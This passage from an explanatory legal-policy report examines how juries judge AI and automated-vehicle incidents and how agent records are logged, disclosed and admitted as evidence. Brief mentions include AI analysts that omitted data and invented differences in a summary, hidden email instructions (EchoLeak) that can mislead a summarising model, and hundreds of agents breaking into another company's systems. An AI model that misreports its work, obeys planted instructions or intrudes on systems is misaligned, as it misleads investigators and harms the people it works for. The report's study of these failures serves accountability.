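Studies of football officials are less consistent. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees who watched in slow motion were more likely to choose a more severe punishment. But in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, Mather and Breivik (2020) showed 60 incidents to 80 elite English officials and found no general bias. The officials judged 54 percent of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56 percent at normal speed, a difference that could easily be chance. Slow motion made them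 judge red-card offences more severely and yellow-card offences less severely, which sharpened the distinction between the two. Caruso's participants are a better guide to jurors, though, because these officials judge tackles for a living.

Negligence cases don't usually depend on intent, but they often depend on how much time someone had to react. In San Francisco, the pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. A reconstruction played at quarter speed stretches that to about three seconds, long enough for a juror to think of several things the car should have done.

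Mather and Breivik quote football guidance that video officials should use slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge the intensity of an offence. A court could likewise use slow motion to establish where the car and the pedestrian were, and normal speed to judge whether a driver could have reacted. The slow clips should be short, because after prolonged slow motion ordinary movement can look up to 30 percent faster, which could bias jurors in the driver's favour. A commentary by perception researchers, *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, therefore recommends showing slow motion as little as possible and not repeating it.

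An agent's trace creates a similar problem. A lawyer may spend an hour with the jury on a directory page that a clerk would look at for 30 seconds, and by then its bold warning will seem impossible to miss. Jurors could first see the page for about as long as the task normally allows, although nobody appears to have tested whether this helps.

### Blame for machines and people

People may also judge the same conduct differently depending on who or what was in control. Most of the evidence suggests that a machine driving alone gets more blame than a human would.

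In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested 967 sitting judges in the United States and Canada. In one experiment, glare from a mirrored building caused a taxi to hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Half of the judges read that the glare had fooled a human driver's eyes, and the other half that it had fooled a self-driving taxi's sensors. The materials stated that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. On average, judges assigned 52 percent of the fault to the taxi when it was self-driving, compared with 43 percent to the driver when a human was driving.

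Those nine points could determine whether the pedestrian recovered anything, because the judges' states bar claims by plaintiffs who are more than half to blame. She would have recovered something from 67 percent of the judges in the self-driving version and 51 percent in the human one. In a second experiment, judges awarded an average of $330,000 for pain and suffering caused by a self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the same injury caused by a human. The median award was $100,000 in both cases, but the human version had more awards of nothing and somewhat fewer very large ones.

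*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found a similar difference in two experiments with 198 and 317 people. Participants blamed both human and automated drivers less when the situation was complex, but they blamed automated drivers more overall. The differences were small, and the sample wasn't representative. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre, such as one made to avoid a danger. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

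The pattern changes when a person and a machine share the driving and both make a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies using scenarios in which a car killed a pedestrian because neither driver swerved. In each study, people blamed the human more than the machine. On a 100-point scale, the gap was about 17 points in the first two studies, but only 2.6 in a nationally representative American sample of 2,000. Much of the gap came from people blaming the machine less when a human was present. In the second study, a machine driving alone scored 76 for blame and causal responsibility, a machine with a human supervisor scored 60, and a machine that was only the backup scored 49.

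By contrast, the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study of shared control in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* is closer to Awad and colleagues' results. It found that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Participants' assumptions about what the machine can do may partly explain these findings. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2024) argues that such assumptions drive blame. If so, a court should tell jurors early on what the system could and couldn't detect, so that they don't rely on assumptions from films or advertisements.

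The evidence on software is newer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to accidental harm, including a data loss and a leaked manuscript. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. A third of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. The jurors often moved the AI's share to the victim or the user.

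A similar shift could hurt the wholesaler. If a lawyer tells jurors that "the AI missed the warning" and the judge then tells them that an AI can't be at fault, some may blame the wholesaler for trusting it. A reconstruction that identifies the contractor's 4,000-character limit as the cause would let them hold the contractor responsible instead. This is a reason to label each part of a reconstruction with the name of whoever controlled it.

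A panel of practitioners could avoid the bias against machines by judging the conduct without knowing whether a human or an AI was in control. The investigator would show the panel the scene and the car's movements, but not its make or any roof sensors. A court can't hide that fact from jurors, but it could hear how such a panel judged the same conduct.

### Designing the display

Experiments on non-experts support some choices of display much better than others:

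| Display choice | Evidence from experiments on non-experts | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Play the event at normal speed | Slow motion increased perceived intent and the sense of available time | That it also distorts judgements of negligence, or of machines |
| Stop before the outcome | Knowing the outcome increased findings of negligence, but a late stop in an animation also biased viewers | Which stopping point is fair |
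| Show the system's view beside the rendered view | No direct test in these studies | That jurors compare the two correctly |
| Mark gaps and uncertainty | Animation increased hindsight bias | That visible marks reduce it |
| Label each part with who controlled it | Mock jurors moved blame from the AI to users and victims | That labels prevent this |
| Link a summary to the raw record | No direct test in these studies | That jurors use the links and notice errors |

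In Benavides v. Tesla, jurors saw a reconstruction of what the car had detected. Showing such a reconstruction beside the view from the driver's seat would let jurors compare what the machine registered with what a person could have seen. They should see the human view first, by itself, because once a coloured box has shown them where the pedestrian is, they can no longer judge when they would have noticed her.

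The label on the box also has to match the software's classification at each moment. In an animation of the Tempe crash, a constant label of "pedestrian" would be false because Uber's software never classified the woman as one. The label should change between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" when the software's classification did.

For the Northgate payment, one half of the screen could show the directory page in a scrollable window, and the other half could show the text that the model received. Jurors need to know that 5,000 characters are missing from that text, but the notice saying so has to go outside the model's half, or they might think the model had received the notice too.

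Fessel and Roese (2011), in *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making*, warn that visual reconstructions make events clearer while masking gaps and uncertainty in the data. For example, if a car's recorder takes two readings a second, the car moves 3.8 metres between readings at 17 mph, but the animation will show smooth motion. The animator could draw measured positions as solid shapes and estimated ones as faint outlines. The timeline should show a range for any event whose time investigators have estimated, and stretches without data should stay blank.

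When an uncertain figure could change the verdict, jurors should see more than one version of the reconstruction. The impact speeds claimed for the Santa Monica collision are consistent with the girl coming into view either 5.1 or 7.4 metres away, depending on the assumed reaction times. A single polished animation would have to show one distance, and jurors would have little reason to suspect that another was possible.

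### Summaries written by AI

The reconstruction of a long trace will often be a written summary, often produced by an AI model. A 40-step task can produce 2 million characters of model input, which would take a person about 23 hours to read. Much of that is repetition, but neither a jury nor an expert could come close to reading the full trace of an incident with hundreds of agents.

It is harder to say how often such summaries are wrong. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it caught its AI analysts omitting data and inventing differences, but it couldn't check enough of their work to give a reliable error rate. A trace may also contain hidden instructions, as the email in the EchoLeak case did, that could mislead the model summarising it.

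A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose one accurately says, "The agent opened Northgate's directory page, received no warning and paid the invoice." Most readers would conclude that the page had no warning. A better summary would say that the page contained a warning at character 6,200 but the model received only the first 4,000 characters. Each claim should link to the saved text that supports it, so that a juror without technical knowledge can open both texts and see the difference.

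Non-experts can check a longer summary by sampling. If someone picks 60 of its statements at random, compares each with the linked passage and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 5 percent. Showing that it is probably below 1 percent would take about 300 statements without an error. The court or the other side should choose the sample, since whoever commissioned the summary would be tempted to pick the easy ones.

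To find what an AI's summary of the trace left out, a person can use ordinary software to list every payment, deletion, message sent outside the firm, human approval and shortened document, then check that the summary covers each one. Checking only the summary's own statements won't reveal omissions. Random sampling of the trace isn't much help, because if one step in 2,000 is decisive, a sample of 60 steps has only a 3 percent chance of including it. An examiner could also plant known events in a copy of the trace and count how many the AI reports. If it misses four of 20 planted warnings, jurors have good reason not to rely on its statement that there were no other warnings.

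Each side could also have a different developer's model summarise the same trace. A person would then read the original passages wherever the summaries disagree, and would always read those around the disputed action.

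## What the law requires to be recorded, disclosed and admitted

Jurors can check a summary against the original passages only if someone kept those passages and the court can obtain and admit them. Separate laws govern recording, disclosure and admission, and they are poorly coordinated. A company can comply with every recording rule that applies to it and still have no copy of what its agent read, which leaves nothing to disclose even under a broad disclosure rule.

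### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that the maker and user need to monitor the system. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and safety components in certain products.

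Article 12 mentions input data only in its minimum requirements for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Logs from these systems must contain the input that led to a match, the database searched, the times of use and the people who verified the result. If a system wrongly matched a passer-by with a suspect, an investigator could look at the image it had used. But the log wouldn't have to include the image of a suspect the system missed, because there was no match.

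For other high-risk systems, a maker could argue that logging times, outputs and error codes is enough. Such a log shows that the system ran but not what input it received. A regulator could read the logging duty more strictly, since risky situations are hard to identify without the input. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, links the duty to finding inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight.

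Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. A firm that keeps logs for only six months would still have them if it discovered a fraud at the end of the quarter, but not if bad advice came to light a year later.

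None of these rules apply yet. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, partly so that technical standards would be ready first.

Most of the systems in this story will remain outside the logging rules even then. Paying a firm's suppliers isn't among the Act's high-risk uses, so the wholesaler's agent would probably have no duty to log anything. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* keeps that arrangement and extends it to machinery, which includes many robots. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including those of Article 19, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For some other products, the Commission may limit the logging duty where product law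 already gives equivalent protection.

### Crash reports and sensor data

US federal rules for automated vehicles focus on reporting crashes. NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, covers crashes in which an automated driving system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or involve a pedestrian. A report contains the place, speed and conditions, along with a written description. It shows that the system was running, but investigators have to request the sensor data separately. Its accuracy also depends on the company's account, and Cruise's account left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

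California goes further in section 38750 of its Vehicle Code, which requires manufacturers to certify, before deploying an autonomous vehicle in the state, that the vehicle has a separate mechanism for storing sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be stored in a read-only format and preserved for three years.

This data shows what the sensors picked up. In San Francisco, 30 seconds would have covered the pedestrian stepping into the crosswalk. But the statute doesn't expressly require storing the software's list of detected objects, or anything from after the impact. A car that stored only the minimum would have no record of the mistaken side-impact classification or of the dragging. In countries that adopt them, the new UN rules cover some of what happens after an impact.

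### What AI providers keep

A language model's provider often holds the text an investigator needs, but only for a short time. By default, OpenAI has kept the inputs and outputs of its business API customers for up to 30 days, mainly to detect abuse. Approved customers can arrange zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store that text in its abuse-monitoring logs.

A hospital has good reason to want such a contract, because text that nobody stores can't leak. But the contract also makes the hospital's own recorder the only source of evidence about what the model received. Even under the 30-day default, the wholesaler could be too late to obtain the text. The AI Act's six-month retention requirement wouldn't help even if the agent were high-risk, because each company has to keep only the logs under its own control.

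### Obtaining the record in a lawsuit

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If an injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts may also require a party to present the evidence in a form that is easy to access and understand, which could mean a readable timeline as well as a file of object codes.

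The Directive also allows a court to presume that a product was defective in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

The Directive's preamble applies the second presumption to products that lack a logging function required by law. If a weak recording rule requires only a log of events, a maker that never saved the model input hasn't breached the rule, and it can't disclose the input either.

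If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for such a claimant, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both when the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions but would usually need a good record to do so, which is probably the Directive's strongest incentive to keep one.

The wholesaler could not use any of this, even if it were in the EU, because only individuals can claim. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, or loss of data that isn't for professional use. A separate AI liability directive would have brought similar disclosure rules to negligence claims, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

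In US federal courts, each side can demand in discovery any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case. That readily includes model inputs, sensor data and scaffold settings. As in Europe, a party can obtain evidence of what the system perceived only if someone saved it.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic data. It applies when a party should have preserved the data for a lawsuit but lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and the data can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data before telling jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable.

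Suppose the Northgate dispute were in a US court and the contractor's system had deleted its logs after 30 days. If nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit by then, the contractor broke no duty. If it left the deletion running after receiving the wholesaler's complaint, it might face a modest remedy, but the harshest only if the wholesaler proved intent. The Directive's presumption for failing to disclose doesn't depend on intent.

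A firm that discovers a harmful action by an AI agent should immediately write to everyone who may hold part of the record, including the model's provider, and ask them to preserve it. A provider that is not a party to the lawsuit may have no duty to keep anything until it receives a court order or subpoena.

### Reporting incidents to authorities

Legislators have not settled what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and used one that includes near misses. The main reporting laws mostly require actual harm, and often a great deal of it:

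| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the authority learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | The provider's account; the authority can also request the system's logs |
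| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| California's SB 53, frontier models | Chiefly catastrophic harm, or loss of control or stolen model weights that lead to death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The date, a short description and why the incident qualifies |
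| New York's RAISE Act, frontier models, from 1 January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | A short description |

A report under any of these laws could record that a system ran and caused harm but omit what the system perceived. The EU rules for high-risk systems provide the best way to get that evidence because the authority can ask for the logs, though the logs may contain no more than Article 12 requires. The same rules require a provider to inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. If a similar rule had covered OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, the company would have had to notify someone before wiping the compromised machines.

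*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, uses that attack as its main example. Hundreds of agents had broken into another company's systems, yet California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, because most of the triggers in the state's law, SB 53, require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. According to GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

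GovAI's author, Zaheed Kara, recommends that legislators:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it
- specify which data frontier developers must preserve
- try out "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early, candid reports
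- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The proposal on preserved data matters most for comparing an AI's conduct with a human's, because a right to investigate is of little use once the model inputs are gone. The safe harbor needs more care. Protecting a company from a regulator's fine might encourage it to report, but protecting it from lawsuits would leave victims to bear their own losses.

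GovAI's proposals concern frontier developers, but other firms build most agents from those developers' models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for a similar gap. The Act defines its scope by the money and computing power spent on training a model, so it can miss a smaller or openly available model that runs with broad permissions. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by autonomy, setting and access to tools, and would spread reporting duties across the supply chain. They also note that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Under their approach, the wholesaler's contractor might have to report that a payment agent had been losing the ends of documents, a fault no frontier developer could have noticed.

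### What a US court will admit

A party that offers a record in a US federal court has to show that it is genuine, and sometimes also that it is reliable. The necessary proof depends on what the party offers:

| Evidence | Main federal rule | What the party has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a log | Evidence Rule 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that the copy matches, for example by its hash |
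| A log that a program produced | Rule 902(13) | A certificate that the process gives an accurate result |
| A summary of a very long trace | Rule 1006 | That the record is too long to examine conveniently in court, and that the other side can inspect the originals |
| An animation that only helps to explain other evidence | Rule 107 | That its usefulness isn't substantially outweighed by dangers such as unfair prejudice |
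| Replays, or a simulation offered as proof | Rule 702 | An expert's sufficient data and reliable method, reliably applied |

A record can be genuine but inaccurate, as when an unbroken hash chain contains a false entry. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction by letting a party authenticate an item with evidence that the process behind it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines the consequences of repealing that rule. An earlier memo for the federal rules committee warned that repeal could make it harder to authenticate even simple machine-generated evidence.

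A record's value as evidence also depends on what a party wants to prove with it. In the Tempe case, the entry "bicycle" was good evidence of what Uber's software had concluded, and was valuable partly because it was wrong. A party offering the same entry to prove that a bicycle was in the road would be relying on the software's judgement, and the court would need evidence that this judgement was reliable. Likewise, the words "no warnings" in the Northgate agent's trace can show what the model wrote but are poor evidence of what was on the page.

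The examiner's replays fit Rule 702 fairly well. She can describe the method, report every run and give a range for the result, and the other side can repeat the test.

The difficulty arises when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. He argues that American evidence rules are mostly adequate for AI but don't squarely prevent a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In the invoice case, the accounts manager might testify that an AI had read the whole trace and found no sign of a fraud warning. She couldn't explain how it had searched, and nobody could cross-examine the AI.

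Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by holding such output to the reliability standards for experts. The first version covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. Many people thought this too broad, including the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group cited in Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that some commentators also disputed the need for a rule because they saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring.

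The Committee's revised draft applies only to artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, allow other proof in exceptional circumstances, and require reasonable notice to the other side. To satisfy it, the wholesaler would have to show that the summarising model had worked from sufficient data, which would tend to reveal what that model had read. But the rule would not require anyone to keep the original agent's inputs.

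The draft is not close to becoming law. In May 2026 the Committee recommended no action for the time being, and the committee above it agreed in June, Proskauer reports. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest effective date more than three years away. The Committee scheduled an October symposium to consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a judge who doubts an AI's summary has to rely on the general rules, including the power to exclude evidence that would mislead jurors.

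### The presumption in England and Wales

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone shows that it may not have been. The party relying on its output must then prove that it was working correctly. The UK government's 2025 consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, acknowledges the damage this presumption can do. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, based on false figures from the Post Office's Horizon accounting software.

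The presumption puts the first burden on the person who may have the least access to the system. Suppose prosecutors accused one of the wholesaler's clerks of knowingly approving a fake invoice, and their evidence was a log entry that read "human approved". The court would presume the entry was correct until the clerk gave a reason to doubt it. To do that, she might need the approval screen and the scaffold's settings, but the presumption doesn't require anyone to have kept either. The court could therefore convict her on the log entry alone, although the entry shows only that the program ran and wrote it.

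The government suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounting figures, and excluding what a device merely records, such as emails, photographs and video. A model input doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it consists largely of emails and web pages that software has selected, converted and sometimes shortened. The Northgate case depends on the shortening, so a court should treat a model input as software-generated evidence. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the government doesn't appear to have published its response.

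Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's draft rules would let a court require anyone who offers acknowledged AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data, its inputs and its prompts, and to support its reliability. Material that a court finds to be undisclosed AI output, such as a deepfake, would be presumptively inadmissible. A party could keep its prompts private, since they may reveal legal strategy, but the judge could then refuse the evidence.

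These rules would produce better evidence of what an AI received than most logging laws do, at least for an AI that helps to prepare a case. The prompt matters because "list the agent's mistakes" and "describe what the agent did" could produce quite different summaries of the same trace. The Ontario committee expected a revised text in November 2026.

### Who may see the record

Wide access to an agent's record lets victims prove their claims, outsiders check a company's account and other developers avoid the same fault. But it may also expose strangers' emails, a maker's trade secrets and the private remarks of employees, who may stop being frank if what they say can be used in court.

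US aviation law settled a similar conflict by setting separate rules for different uses of a recording. It forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release cockpit voice recordings to the public, though the Board publishes the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident. Someone who sues can obtain more only if a judge reviews the material privately and finds that a fair trial requires it. The judge must then restrict its use to that case. The law also bars parties from using the Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but they can use its factual findings. A plaintiff in the Tempe case could have used the investigators' timeline of Uber's classifications, but not the Board's opinion of the probable cause.

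This compromise would suit much of an agent's record. Conversations among supervising employees resemble those in a cockpit, and investigators' interviews with engineers need protection if the engineers are to admit mistakes. The model input, tool calls and settings are more like flight data. A company shouldn't be able to hide records it already had by giving them to a safety investigator.

A reasoning trace is harder to classify. The model has no privacy to protect, but using traces regularly in court could make later ones less candid. A judge could review the trace privately, then release the passages a fair trial requires, as with a cockpit recording.

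American law treats repairs similarly. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, but a court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the defendant disputes this. The contractor could therefore raise its 4,000-character limit straight after the fraud, and the wholesaler couldn't use the change to prove negligence or a defect. The contractor would still have to preserve the old configuration.

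A copyright case brought by The New York Times and others against OpenAI tested how courts balance the need for evidence against the privacy of people who aren't involved in a case. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices, though it said the order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended that September by agreement, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

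The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations, including users' prompts and the model's answers, with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A protective order also restricted who could read the conversations and for what purpose, but the privacy of people outside the case still depended on how well OpenAI removed the identifying details.

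A sample can show how a model usually behaves, such as how often it reproduces newspaper articles. It could also help the wholesaler find other payments that followed a shortened page. But to judge the Northgate payment, the examiner needs one complete record, including the supplier's name and account number, because they are part of the evidence. The parties could replace each unrelated customer's name with a consistent label, such as "Customer 12", so that she can still follow who did what. They could give her the key if a name turns out to matter.

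Companies often seek a broader exception for trade secrets than they should get, as with the heavily redacted engineering report on the Cruise crash. When courts order disclosure, the Product Liability Directive requires them to protect trade secrets, which they can do by limiting access to named people or by publishing a redacted version. A maker might reasonably keep its source code and model weights private, but it has a much weaker case for withholding what its system received and did in the seconds or steps before someone was harmed.
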